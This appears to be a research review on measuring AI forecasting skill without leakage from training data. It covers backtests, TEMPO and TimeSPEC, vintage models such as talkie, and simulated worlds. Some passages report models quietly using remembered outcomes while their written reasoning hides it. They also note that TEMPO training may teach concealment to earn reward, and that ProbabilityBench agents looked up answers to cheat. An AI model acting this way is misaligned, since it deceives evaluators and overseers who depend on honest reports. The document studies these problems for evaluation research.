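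News-based questions also leave out things that stopped being newsworthy. In 2024, someone might reasonably have asked a forecaster to predict a company's revenue in late 2025. If the company closed early in 2025, few later articles would mention it, so the question and its correct answer, zero, would probably never enter the dataset.

### Telling a model to forget

The easiest way to keep a model from using its memory of past events would be to tell it to ignore everything after a given date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by telling nine models to use only what people knew before January 2023. The models answered 477 questions from Metaculus tournaments, of which about 200 had settled before every model's cutoff and the rest after all of them. Human forecasters had found the two sets about equally hard, with Brier scores of 0.232 on the older questions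 and 0.243 on the newer ones, so a model that followed the instruction should also have scored about the same on both.

The models did much better on the older questions, and the instruction removed only 48% of that advantage. It removed 91% for business questions but only a third for politics, perhaps because the training text covers elections and wars so heavily. When asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 100% and mentioned that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had already ratified the new membership, which they did that March.

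Such open violations were rare. Models trained to reason at length kept a larger advantage on the older questions than other models did (0.097 against 0.067), even though 98.8% of their written explanations did not refer to later events. They could apparently use what they remembered without mentioning it, so reading a model's reasoning is a poor way to check a backtest.

*Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) describes a check that doesn't require knowing the model's cutoff. The researchers gave models American growth, inflation and interest rates from spring 2005 and asked for the interest rate a year later, with an instruction to use no other knowledge from after May 2002. They then gave the same figures but said that the date was February 2030. A model that followed the instruction should give the same range of forecasts both times, since only the date had changed. None of the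 tested models did. A mismatch doesn't prove that a model used later knowledge, because a forecaster who knew nothing from after 2002 might still have reason to treat 2030 differently from 2005. But economists who backtest models on old data usually assume that the instruction works, and this test gives them an easy way to find out if it doesn't.

Better-worded prompts help to some extent. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, asked models to restate their pretended cutoff and then recall relevant facts from before it. They tested this on 900 wars, battles and other events, with cutoffs up to nine years before each one. In 90% of cases, Meta's Llama 3.3 correctly denied that the event had happened, up from 72% with a plain instruction.

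The method worked less well when knowledge of events after the cutoff affected the answer only indirectly. On questions about the consequences of those events, the three models gave the right answer 59% to 70% of the time. Forecasting questions are more like these, because later events can affect the answer in many ways. Asking for step-by-step reasoning often lowered the success rate, and GPT-4o's fell from 51% to 25% on these questions.

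### Checking claims and training for restraint

If a model doesn't reliably leave out later information, another program can check its work. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) describes TimeSPEC, a system that splits a model's explanation into separate factual claims. It searches for the date each claim became public and discards any from after the forecast's cutoff date. The model then looks for older evidence to replace them, and a final step makes the forecast using only the question and the approved claims.

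To measure leakage, Zhang and colleagues calculate the share of a forecast's reasoning that comes from claims that are too new, giving more weight to claims that change the forecast more. With ordinary date-filtered search, the shares for three models were 13.1%, 8.9% and 4.7%. TimeSPEC reduced them to 1.8%, 1.0% and 0.8%, and the models' Brier scores worsened by 0.015 or less. On 827 questions that settled after all the models' cutoffs, where any leakage had to come from the search results, the leaked share with date-filtered search was still 17% to 18%.

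TimeSPEC can check only what a model writes. The model that makes the final forecast can still draw on what it learned in training, so its answer might be suspiciously accurate even if the claims behind it are all acceptable.

In *TEMPO*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tried to train a model not to use information from after the forecast date. During training, the model writes several answers to each question, and a checker counts the claims in each answer that rely on such information, called leaks. If any answer contains a leak, every answer in the group is rewarded only according to its own number of leaks (1 for none, 0.61 for one, 0.37 for two, and so on). The model earns rewards for accuracy only when no answer in the group contains a leak. Across three tasks and two models, the share of claims that were leaks fell from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%.

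The table gives results for the newer model, Qwen3.5-35B. Accuracy runs from 0 to 1, but the scale differs by task. The brackets give the share of claims that were too new. The last column gives the untrained model's results on events after its cutoff.

| Task | Instruction only | TimeSPEC | TEMPO | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking shares by return | 0.690 (12.7%) | 0.590 (1.5%) | 0.630 (2.4%) | 0.497 (0.2%) |
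| Predicting athletes' pay | 0.558 (11.9%) | 0.656 (0.7%) | 0.631 (1.7%) | 0.549 (0.4%) |
| Predicting court rulings | 0.675 (2.1%) | 0.811 (0.8%) | 0.741 (0.6%) | 0.647 (0.0%) |

The trained model's lead over the last column, which the TEMPO paper treats as evidence of genuine prediction, could also arise because training taught the model to hide its use of memory. The models could have read about the outcomes of all the training questions, so an answer that drew on memory without saying so would appear free of leaks and earn a high reward for accuracy. The share rankings are a reason for concern because the untrained model did no better on new events than a random ranking, which scores 0.5 on average. The old and new events may also differ in difficulty, and testing the trained model on the new ones would help to separate these explanations. The method requires access to a model's weights,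 so outside researchers can't apply it to most of the leading models.

### Filtered search and frozen archives

The safest design excludes any question that settled before the model's cutoff, then controls what the model can find. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) did this for 27 combinations of models and settings on 300 multiple-choice questions. Each search had a date limit, and a second model removed results that seemed to contain newer information. The second model wasn't shown the question, so it couldn't keep or remove results according to the answer. In a later audit of 10,000 results that had passed the filter, 137 (1.37%) contained facts from after the date limit.

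That is a low rate per result, but a forecast uses several results. If leaks were independent, a model that read eight results would have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one leaked fact, though that fact might be unrelated to the question.

When Ma and colleagues also ran four of the models with the date limit but without the second filter, the models' scores rose by 12.65 to 16.35 points out of 100. The best and worst of the 27 combinations were only 11 points apart under the full rules, so a difference in filtering could affect scores more than a difference between models. Leakage accounted for only part of the gain, because the filter, which kept only 40% to 43% of the results, also discarded some legitimate evidence, such as published schedules of future events.

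Pages in a frozen archive can't change after researchers collect them. For *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled such an archive of 18.8 million dated news articles, along with 1,568 events from the prediction market Polymarket. They tested 12 models on 230 of the events, all from spring 2026, and asked the models for new forecasts as each event approached. The program that ranks the articles uses a model published in 2025, so it can't have learned which stories would matter in 2026. An article with the wrong date could still leak the outcome to the models.

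Access to the archive improved every model's Brier score. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.546, compared with 0.498 for market prices, which the models couldn't see. These scores add up the squared errors for all the possible answers, so lower is better. Giving each answer an equal chance scored 0.771 on average. The market's lead may partly reflect information that wasn't in the archive.

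### Why before-and-after scores can't measure leakage

Researchers can't be certain they have removed all leakage, so they also look for signs of it in the scores. The standard check is to compare a model's accuracy on events before and after its cutoff. If the model does much better on the earlier events, they suspect that the answers were in its training data.

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, applied this check to five leading models, using only ForecastBench questions that had settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so the models couldn't have remembered the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older half of the questions than on the newer half, by as much as 0.061 in Brier score relative to the crowd forecast. The standard check would have wrongly attributed this difference to memory in all four.

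Even when a model hasn't memorised any answers, its accuracy tends to fall as questions move further past its training cutoff, probably because its knowledge of recent events goes out of date. Memorising the answers to the earlier questions would produce the same pattern.

Zhang and Stadie prove that a larger backtest can't solve this. Let *m* be the model's average Brier score on events before the cutoff, *h* the score it would have earned honestly, and *L* the improvement due to leakage. Then

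*m* = *h* − *L*.

The backtest measures only *m*, the model's score after any improvement from leakage. If *m* is 0.12, the score without leakage might also be 0.12, or it might be 0.20, with leakage lowering it by 0.08. In principle, it could be as high as 1, the worst possible score. More questions make the estimate of *m* more precise, but they don't show how much leakage lowered it.

Equal scores on events before and after the training cutoff don't show that a backtest is free of leakage. Suppose a model scores 0.15 on both sets, where lower is better. The earlier questions might have been harder for it, so that without leakage it would have scored 0.20 on them.

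### Why a little leakage goes a long way

Leakage doesn't have to give a model the whole answer to distort its score. Suppose the model's honest forecast would be *H* and the outcome is *Y*, which is 1 or 0. Leaked information moves the forecast some share *w* of the way from *H* to *Y*, so the model reports

*P* = (1 − *w*)*H* + *wY*.

Subtracting *Y* from both sides gives the remaining error:

*P* − *Y* = (1 − *w*)(*H* − *Y*).

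Let *b* be the honest Brier score, (*H* − *Y*)². The model's actual score is then (1 − *w*)²*b*, and the inflation is the difference between the two:

*b* − (1 − *w*)²*b* = *b*·*w*(2 − *w*).

A model that moves its forecast halfway to the truth (*w* = 0.5) halves its error, which cuts the squared error to a quarter. It therefore gets *w*(2 − *w*) = 75% of the benefit of knowing the answer. At *w* = 0.3, it gets 51%.

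The other factor, *b*, makes the inflation largest for surprising events. Suppose an event happened and an honest forecast would have given it a 20% chance. If leaked information moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 60%, the score improves from 0.64 to 0.16, a gain of 0.48. If the honest forecast had been 90%, the same halfway move would have gained only 0.0075. A backtest on the fall of the Soviet Union or the 2008 financial crisis would therefore be especially misleading, because these events surprised most forecasters and the training text describes them at length.

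The formula assumes that leaked information always moves a forecast towards the truth, but a false report or a misremembered date could move it away from it.

### A jump at the cutoff and a clean comparison model

Measuring leakage requires some information from outside the backtest. Zhang and Stadie propose two sources.

One way to detect leakage, where a model remembers outcomes from its training data, is to compare its accuracy just before and just after its training cutoff. A model's general knowledge is about as useful for an event a week before the cutoff as for one a week after, so accuracy that comes from forecasting skill should change gradually across that date. Remembered outcomes stop at the cutoff, so leakage makes accuracy drop suddenly there. If the Brier score is 0.12 just before the cutoff and 0.17 just after, leakage explains the increase of 0.05. Li and colleagues found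 that GPT-5.1's error rose by about 0.13 at its September 2024 cutoff and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose by about 0.17 at its January 2025 cutoff.

This method works only if the cutoff date is roughly correct and accuracy without leakage would not jump at that date. It also measures leakage only near the cutoff. News often takes time to enter the training text, and some outcomes are obvious before they become official. Both effects shrink the jump in accuracy, so a small jump doesn't rule out more leakage for earlier events.

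The other way to estimate leakage is to compare the tested model with a second model that can't have memorised any of the answers. Suppose the tested model's Brier score is 0.12 on events before its training cutoff and 0.20 on events after it, while the second model scores 0.17 and 0.20 on the same questions. The second model's increase of 0.03 reflects the age and difficulty of the questions. The tested model's increase is 0.05 larger, so the estimate of leakage is 0.05 and the corrected score for the earlier events is 0.17.

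The clean model doesn't have to be as accurate as the tested one, but its accuracy has to change between the two periods by the same amount as the tested model's would without leakage. A weak model may do badly in both periods because it can't use recent knowledge, and the method then counts the tested model's legitimate knowledge as leakage. When Zhang and Stadie compared Qwen3.5 with the old GPT-3.5 Turbo, their estimate of leakage rose to 0.055. With GPT-5, a better match, they found no significant leakage.

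### Testing the methods on planted leaks

To test whether these methods work, Zhang and Stadie created a known amount of leakage. They trained two copies of a Qwen3.5 model on 95 million tokens (words or pieces of words), which included invented news articles for a set of 988 forecasting questions. Both copies received the same text, except that only one copy's articles stated the outcomes. Each question had between 0 and 64 articles.

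With no articles, the two copies scored almost the same. One article improved the Brier score of the copy with the outcomes by about 0.01, sixteen by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. With 64 articles, the improvement was 0.010 for the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 for the hardest fifth. These results broadly fit the formula, though it predicted too much inflation for the hardest questions, where the model made less use of the articles.

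The cutoff method detected the leak but overestimated its size. It gave a jump of 0.052, about twice the true average inflation of 0.024. One reason was that 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", so the model learned to lean towards "no" in general, which made its forecasts worse on later questions and widened the gap. A jump at the cutoff is therefore good evidence of contamination, but subtracting it from a backtest score could overcorrect.

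### What the methods found in leading models

Zhang and Stadie then looked for jumps in DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, using two newer models for comparison. None had a significant jump at its own cutoff. They also compared clean models with five that had looked suspicious under the standard check, and none of the five showed significant leakage after the correction.

A more sensitive test did find signs of leakage in GPT-5.5. ForecastBench keeps the forecasts that related OpenAI models made before the outcomes were known, so they can't contain leaks. GPT-5.5's lead over those forecasts was 0.078 larger in the 90 days before its December 2025 cutoff than in the 90 days after, with a 95% interval from 0.057 to 0.124. The result depends on only 60 questions from before the cutoff. Zhang and Stadie also found apparent jumps of up to 0.048 at dates with no cutoff, which gives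 some idea of the noise.

The negative results don't rule out small leaks, because the tests could reliably detect only leakage larger than about 0.05 to 0.11, depending on the model. They could easily have missed inflation of about 0.04, which is what the sixteen planted articles per question had produced. They could also have missed a leak larger than the 0.020 by which superforecasters led the best AI model in October 2025.

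### How far back a clean backtest can reach

A backtest can avoid memorised outcomes only if its events happened after the model's cutoff. Claude Opus 4.7 has a cutoff of January 2026, so as of December 2026 such a test can cover at most about eleven months. Published tests often cover much shorter periods. Every event in Forecast-Dojo's test set opened and closed between March and May 2026. OracleProto set the as-of date one day before each question settled.

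Older models allow tests over longer horizons because more time has passed since their training cutoffs. GPT-4o's stated cutoff of October 2023 leaves about three years of later events to test it on, but much better models have since replaced it. Little time has passed since a new model's cutoff, so the most capable models usually have the shortest test periods.

The methods for measuring leakage don't overcome this limit. The jump at the cutoff reflects events within a few months of it, so it provides little information about how well a model remembers 2016. To correct a backtest that starts in 2016, researchers would need a comparison model that was trained on nothing newer but used recent knowledge in the same way as a current model. No such model exists, and one trained only on text from before 2016 would probably be a poor match.

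A clean backtest can still show whether a current model finds relevant evidence and gives sensible probabilities over weeks or months, but it can't directly test the model's probabilities for 2036 or 2050. Checking a ten-year forecast against a known outcome today requires a model trained only on text that is at least ten years old.

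## Models trained only on old text

A language model trained only on text from before 1931 can't have read about anything that happened later. Researchers can ask it for the probability that India will be independent by 1950 and score the answer immediately, because the outcome is already known. They can also ask about 1940, 1960 and 1980, and so test forecasts made about 10, 30 and 50 years ahead in one afternoon.

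The best-known of these vintage models is talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on 260 billion tokens of English (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). So far, they and others have measured how surprising later events are to such models, but nobody appears to have published scored probability forecasts from such a model over a span of decades.

### Building a model that stops in 1930

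Talkie's training text consists of books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Levine and colleagues chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because American copyright on works up to that date has expired.

The first job is to date every document, and library catalogue dates are unreliable. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar model, TypewriterLM, which has 7.2 billion parameters. Nearly 98% of its 54 billion training tokens come from books in Harvard's library. A catalogue may date every volume of a periodical to the year of its first issue. *Mineral Resources of the United States* began in 1882, so a later volume passed the date filter and added the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 to the training data. An early version of the model also described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because of a journal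 of the House of Representatives that began in 1789.

Old Chinese books are even harder to date, because the open collections give no publication dates. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, at first dated each book by the earliest dynasty name in its opening lines. This put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. When Liu gave the model trained on these books the names of successive emperors' reigns up to the one current in 1840, it continued with the first character of the next reign's name. Nobody in 1840 could have known that name, though the model's answer could be mistaken for foresight. Unguessable facts like this are useful for detecting leaks, because a correct answer almost has to come from later text.

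Even a correctly dated book can contain newer writing, such as a modern introduction or footnotes. Levine and colleagues trained a program to recognise runs of words typical of later periods and used it to filter out suspect documents. Liu used a current language model to re-date the Chinese books and deleted paragraphs with modern names or dates. A second audit looked for signs of later writing that the cleaning rules had not used. It still found at least four whole books from after 1840, and 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor in one medical classic.

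Printed pages also have to be converted to digital text. Ordinary scanning software makes so many errors that a model trained on its output achieves only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. Simple automatic cleaning raises this to 70%. Newer AI transcription is more accurate, but Levine and colleagues found that it sometimes inserts modern facts into the old text.

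The last step is to teach the model to answer questions. The usual training examples would bring in modern knowledge, so Levine and colleagues made new ones from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and guides to letter-writing. They then had Anthropic's Claude grade talkie's answers, which let some modern influence back in. After this stage, a smaller version of talkie wrote in bulleted lists. Luo and colleagues were stricter and allowed only answers made from the words of a passage printed before 1914, plus a short list of words like "the" and "this". A tester can avoid modern influence from this step by using the base model, the version before this training, and reading the probabilities it assigns to different sentences.

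### How much later text got in

When asked who was president in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed three New Deal laws. Levine and colleagues report that it also has some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

Luo and colleagues measured such leaks with questions about 1,744 events. The chat version of talkie gave correct details that were not in the question for 53% of the events before its cutoff and for about nine (0.9%) of the 1,025 later ones. If it recalls leaked events as often as events from before the cutoff, about 1.7% of the later events leaked. The true share could be higher, because leaked events probably appear in fewer documents and the model is less likely to recall them, or lower, because some of the nine may have been lucky guesses.

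Either figure is small, but a few leaks about the Second World War would do more harm than trivial leaks spread evenly, because the war affects the answers to so many questions about the following decades. Leaks also don't always show in a model's answers. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie's forecast was that a second world war was unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", although the forecast included a warning about flashpoints between China and Japan and between Italy and Yugoslavia.

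Talkie also predicted that steamships would link London and New York in ten days in 2026, although the fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about five. The model was trained on a great deal of text much older than its cutoff, so it may treat a date well before 1930 as the present. TypewriterLM has the same problem, since most of its training text dates from the nineteenth century. A forecast meant to look 20 years ahead may therefore be looking 40 or 50 years ahead. One remedy is to include newspaper articles from late 1930 in the question.

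There is some evidence, from a task much narrower than forecasting a war, that a model first trained on old text can make use of newer text. *NoLBERT Calls It* (Vatsal, 2026) took a model trained on text from 1976 to 1995 and trained it further on company earnings calls up to 2023. Given a company's two previous calls, the model forecast which words executives would say in 2025 and 2026 about as well as models that had started from modern text.

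Another objection is that surviving archives over-represent people who could write and whose papers someone kept. *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* argues that these models reproduce the archive rather than the minds of the period. A poor forecast from talkie therefore doesn't show that well-informed people in 1930 would have done badly. The objection matters less for judging AI systems, because they also have to forecast from whatever text they were given.

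### Surprise, in bits per byte

To see how well talkie anticipated the future, Levine and colleagues took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* and measured how much each one surprised the model. A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text by predicting each word from the words before it. The measure is

surprise = −log₂(probability of the text) ÷ length of the text in bytes,

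where a byte is about one letter. If a model gives a 60-byte sentence a probability of 1 in 2⁷², the surprise is 72 ÷ 60 = 1.2 bits per byte. Dividing by the length stops long descriptions from looking more surprising than short ones.

Talkie's average surprise rose after 1930, most sharply for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Active History's *The Archive is Not a Toy* objected that the announcement makes claims about prediction without the evidence needed to reproduce them. Levine and colleagues had called the test an early attempt. Luo and colleagues have since found a similar rise using a public set of 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines for 1700 to 2025. The table gives Luo and colleagues' results for some of the models, in bits per byte.

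| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Events before cutoff | Events after cutoff | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 1.65 | 1.96 | 1.19 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 1.46 | 2.04 | 1.40 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 1.24 | 1.60 | 1.30 |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 1.14 | 1.61 | 1.41 |
| Llama 3.1 | 2023 | 8 billion | 0.86 | 1.21 | 1.42 |

Llama 3.1 is a modern model from Meta, and its later events all date from within about two years of its cutoff, while talkie's stretch over 95 years. The two models' ratios are almost equal, but Llama's should be much lower if the ratio measured how foresight declines as the horizon lengthens. This suggests that the ratio mainly measures something else, though Llama's figure is rough because it rests on only 38 events.

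Much of that something is wording. A description is surprising if the event was unlikely or if the words for it are unfamiliar, and the two add up:

−log₂ P(text) ≈ −log₂ P(event) − log₂ P(wording, given the event).

An event with a 1% chance contributes 6.6 bits of surprise, or 0.07 bits per byte in a 100-byte description. Talkie's average rose by 0.47 bits per byte, or about 47 bits for a description of that length. Someone in 1930 who was certain that people would reach the Moon by 1969 would still have found the names "NASA", "Apollo 11" and "Neil Armstrong" very surprising.

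Liu's experiments with Chinese court annals support the same conclusion. Events after 1840 were 38% more surprising to the model than events up to 1820, relative to a modern model on the same text. But the increase began in the 1820s, before the intended cutoff, because the court chronicles in the training text stop in 1820. Adding later court records to a smaller model's training text cut the increase from 33% to 16%. Liu concludes that the measure reflects how much of a period's record the model's training text included.

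The levelling-off after the 1960s is therefore hard to interpret. Talkie's foresight may have run out by then, or the share of unfamiliar words may have stopped growing. Leaks could also have delayed the rise, since the known ones concern the 1930s and 1940s and would make events from those decades less surprising.

### Pairing true events with plausible false ones

A better test compares a true description with a false one written in the same kind of language. For example, "By 1950 India was independent of Britain" and "By 1950 India was still under British rule" contain no words that would have seemed strange to a reader in 1930. The wording has a similar effect on the probability the model assigns to each sentence, so the difference between the two probabilities mostly reflects which outcome the model rates as more likely.

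The comparison also gives a probability. Suppose the true sentence has 40 bits of surprise and the false one has 43. The model then assigns the true one 2³ = 8 times the probability of the false one. If these are the only two possibilities, its forecast for the true one is 8/9, or 89%, which gives a Brier score of 0.012. With a few hundred such pairs for each decade, a tester could plot the model's skill against the forecast horizon.

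Anyone writing the false sentences today knows what happened, and may unintentionally make them sound less natural than the true ones. It's safer to start from a complete list drawn up in 1930, such as every territory then under colonial rule, and ask the model the same question about each entry. The list supplies both true and false cases, along with a base rate to beat. Small differences in wording still matter, because a model may rate one phrase as more likely whatever the question is. One fix is to word the question in several ways and drop it if the answers disagree. Another is to measure the model's bias towards each phrase using a question with no content, then subtract it.

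*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) is a partial precedent. It tested language models on real events and invented ones, such as Gutenberg building a press that could print books in any language at once. But its Classical Chinese model was trained on undated text, so the comparison tests knowledge of the past and can't show forecasting ability.

### Models with a cutoff for every year

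Economists have built dated models for a different reason, to test trading and forecasting methods on past data without leakage. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Malamud and colleagues, 2026) describes models of up to 4 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of web text filtered by date, with a version for each month from 2013 to 2024. These models score close to ordinary ones of similar size on general tests but still trail them on several tasks. Another family, ChronoGPT, has about 1.55 billion parameters and a version for the end of each year from 1999 to 2024.

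These models could already be tested on long-range questions. The 1999 version of ChronoGPT could forecast events in 2009 and 2024, and Kelly and colleagues' 2013 models could make ten-year forecasts that can now be checked against 2023. Their training text also describes a world much closer to the present than talkie's does, with the internet and most of today's countries. However, published tests have mostly covered share returns and current economic growth, over days or months.

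### Why chance is the wrong baseline

Dated models can also serve as a control group. To judge whether a model has foresight or memory, testers often compare it with random guessing, assuming that a model with neither would do no better. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, November 2026) found that such a model can do better.

In one test, models were given only a date and asked whether American economic growth in that quarter was above 2% a year, for 100 quarters from 2000 to 2024. The answers were scored by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen "yes" case than to a randomly chosen "no" case. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 70% and 50% to two quarters with growth above 2%, and 60% and 30% to two quarters without it. The model ranks three of the four yes-no pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.75.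 Guessing gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC measures only discrimination, so a model can have a high AUC and very poor calibration.

Arunkumar and colleagues report AUCs of up to about 0.64 for models whose training text ended before most of the outcomes they were tested on. The model that reached 0.64 was a version of ChronoGPT with a 2011 cutoff, whose training text could have covered 47 of the 100 outcomes. On the quarters from 2012 onwards, which that text could not have covered, it still scored about 0.60. In a second test, predicting whether the Federal Reserve raised or lowered interest rates on a given date, a set of models whose training text ended before the decisions reached 0.79 on 31 cases.

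A model can rank many pairs correctly without foresight about particular quarters if it happens to lean towards "yes" for dates in a period when strong growth was more common. Not every dated model benefited from such a lean. The AUC was 0.48 when each question about growth went to a ChronoGPT version from before the outcome.

The same thing could inflate a vintage model's score. If testers ask talkie whether each of many inventions would exist by 1940, 1960 and 1980, a rule that gives later dates higher probabilities will do well without any understanding of the inventions. So testers should compare a vintage model, question by question, with such simple rules and with other models that can't know the answers. Seven modern models scored between 0.66 and 0.83 on the growth questions, and six of them beat the ChronoGPT control by more than chance would explain. If the baseline had been 0.5,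 the weakest of the seven would also have seemed to remember outcomes, though it scored only 0.02 more than the version of ChronoGPT with the 2011 cutoff.

### How much knowing the future helps

Keeping later data out of training would matter little if that data made no difference to forecasts. Chen, Chen and colleagues tested whether it does in *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (September 2026), using models that forecast share returns from numbers alone. For a forecast made in January 2010, they compared a model trained on returns up to December 2009 with versions trained up to the ends of 2010, 2011 and 2012. Every version received the same history of returns as input.

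The models trained on future data usually did worse. Among models trained on American returns and forecasting the American market, the versions trained on future data had a higher average error in 18 of 20 combinations of model and horizon. The median gap was about 6% of the error from simply forecasting the historical average. Adding the last year before the forecast to the training data reduced the error by 0.7% of that benchmark, while adding the year after the forecast raised it by 5.7%. Among models trained on returns from around the world, the versions trained on future data had a median advantage of 1.4%.

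Simple algebra shows how this can happen. If a forecast is wrong by *e* and later training moves it by *d*, the new squared error is

(*e* − *d*)² = *e*² − 2*ed* + *d*².

If a forecast is off by 4 points, moving it 2 points in the right direction cuts the squared error from 16 to 4, while moving it 2 points in the wrong direction raises it to 36. If half the moves go each way, the average squared error is 20, which is worse than leaving the forecast alone. In the American data, the later versions changed their forecasts a lot but not often enough in the right direction.

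Reading about what happened differs from learning general patterns from future prices, because text can state an outcome outright. In Zhang and Stadie's experiment, planted news articles improved a language model's scores. Vatsal found that testing on years a model had already read about inflated a modern text model's score 5.5 times as much as that of the model first trained on text from 1976 to 1995. Arunkumar and colleagues, by contrast, added language models' readings of central-bank documents to forecasts of current economic growth. Using models that might have seen later text, instead of models that could not have, changed the forecast error by anything from a 0.9% increase to a 3.4% reduction. The test could reliably detect only reductions of about 9% or more.

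There is no standard amount to subtract from a backtest score when the model was trained on later data, because that data's effect on accuracy depends on the training text and the question, and can be negative. Chen and colleagues studied forecasts only 1 to 12 months ahead. Over decades, training on text that contains the answer could improve accuracy much more, because forecasts made without it have more room for error.

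### What a small old model could show about a large new one

Talkie is far weaker than the systems people now ask about 2050, and it has no search tool. On a test of choosing a sensible ending for a description of an everyday scene, it got 50% right. OpenAI's GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with about an eighth as many parameters, got 49%. Levine and colleagues trained a "twin" of Talkie on modern web pages, with the same design and amount of computing. Talkie does worse than the twin on standard tests, but removing questions about things unknown in 1930 roughly halves the gap.

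Talkie's knowledge may be better than its conversation suggests. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) is a set of questions about the English-speaking world from 1831 to 1930. It scores models on the probability they give to authentic answers from the period over wrong or anachronistic ones. Talkie came first, with a Brier score of 0.157 against 0.161 for a modern model more than five times its size. When models had to write their own answers, those trained only on old text could not compete with commercial systems. A forecasting test should therefore use the probabilities talkie gives to possible answers rather than the answers it writes.

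Levine and colleagues planned to release a larger model, comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020, in the summer of 2026. Neither that model nor the follow-up work on forecasting that they promised appears to have come out by early December. The supply of old text is fixed, and they estimate it at over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model like the one behind the original ChatGPT. Such a model would still be four years behind current systems.

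Suppose someone ran the paired test on talkie and found a skill of 15% against the base rate at five years, 8% at 20 years and 0% at 40 years. Readers could infer little about a current system's skill from the absolute figures. As with the ten-year scores due in 2034, the positive result at 20 years would show that the subject is partly predictable that far ahead, but the 0% at 40 years might only reflect talkie's weakness.

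The rate at which skill declines over longer forecasts might carry over to current systems better than the level of skill. In this example, talkie loses about half its skill between five-year and 20-year forecasts. A better model would lose a similar share if the loss came from wars and inventions that nobody could foresee, but less if it came from talkie's inability to reason through several steps. Levine and colleagues intend to train vintage models of several sizes on the same text, which would help to separate these explanations. Even then, applying the pattern to a current system would mean extrapolating far beyond the sizes tested.

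The web-trained twin could help relate talkie's results to current systems. It can answer questions about the year or two after its own cutoff, and talkie can answer similar ones about 1931 and 1932. If the two do about equally well, talkie's results at 20 years become a reasonable guess for the twin's. Researchers can then compare the twin with current systems on the same modern questions. That comparison would cover only short horizons, so it wouldn't show whether the twin and current systems lose skill at the same rate over longer ones.

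The same Depression and world war also affected the outcomes of every forecast from 1930. A curve from talkie alone would therefore show how predictable one unusually violent period was. Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, would allow tests from several starting points with models of the same size. ChronoGPT could add starting points from 1999 onwards.

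## Simulated worlds whose future can be run

Researchers can test a forecaster on a simulated world, such as a strategy game or an epidemic model. They run the simulation for a while, show the forecaster what has happened so far, record its probabilities and let the simulation continue. Decades of simulated time may take only minutes, and a newly generated world can't appear in any model's training data. Researchers can also rerun the future from the same starting point with different random events, which is impossible with real history.

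### How repeated runs reveal the true probability

A single outcome can't show whether a 70% forecast should have been 60%. In a simulator, researchers can run the same starting point 1,000 times. If the event happens in 610 runs, its true probability is about 61%, with a standard error of

√(0.61 × 0.39 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 1.5 percentage points.

That is enough to show that 70% was too high on this question, but finding out whether the forecaster's probabilities are usually too high requires testing it from a variety of starting points.

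Repeated runs also make scoring more precise. Once researchers know the true probability *p*, they can score a forecast *f* only on its squared distance from *p*, (*f* − *p*)², and leave out *p*(1 − *p*), the part of the Brier score that even a perfect forecaster gets on average.

A forecast should be judged against how often the event follows across all the games that could have produced the report the forecaster saw. Suppose two games produce identical reports, but hidden troops make war 90% likely in one and 10% likely in the other. If the two games are equally common, the right forecast from the report is 50%. Rerunning only one of them from its saved state would make that forecast look wrong by 40 percentage points.

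*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) calculates this standard exactly for three simple worlds. In one, a memo gives some facts about a company and leaves out others. For a healthcare company with strong cash flow but limited access to refinancing, the chance of default within a year is 12.3%, averaged over everything the memo leaves out. Models see 25 example memos with their outcomes before they judge a new one. Of 16 models, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the true probabilities in one world and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in the other two.

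Known probabilities can also expose cheating in a way that backtests on real events can't. Some AI agents in Dai and colleagues' tests looked up the answers and got every outcome right, but when measured against the true probabilities, their answers were less accurate than the best possible honest forecasts. For example, an agent that looks up that the healthcare company survived and reports a 0% chance of default gets a perfect Brier score, but its forecast is 12.3 percentage points from the true probability.

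### A strategy game as the world

In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) built a larger test on Freeciv, a game in which civilisations found cities, develop technologies and fight wars. They ran 11 games between computer-controlled players and stopped each at turn 60. A program wrote a report of roughly 300 lines on the state of the game and its history. From these reports, models answered 4,655 yes-or-no questions and 2,310 questions with numerical answers, such as how many cities a civilisation would have at turn 240. The forecasts reached 30 to 210 turns ahead.

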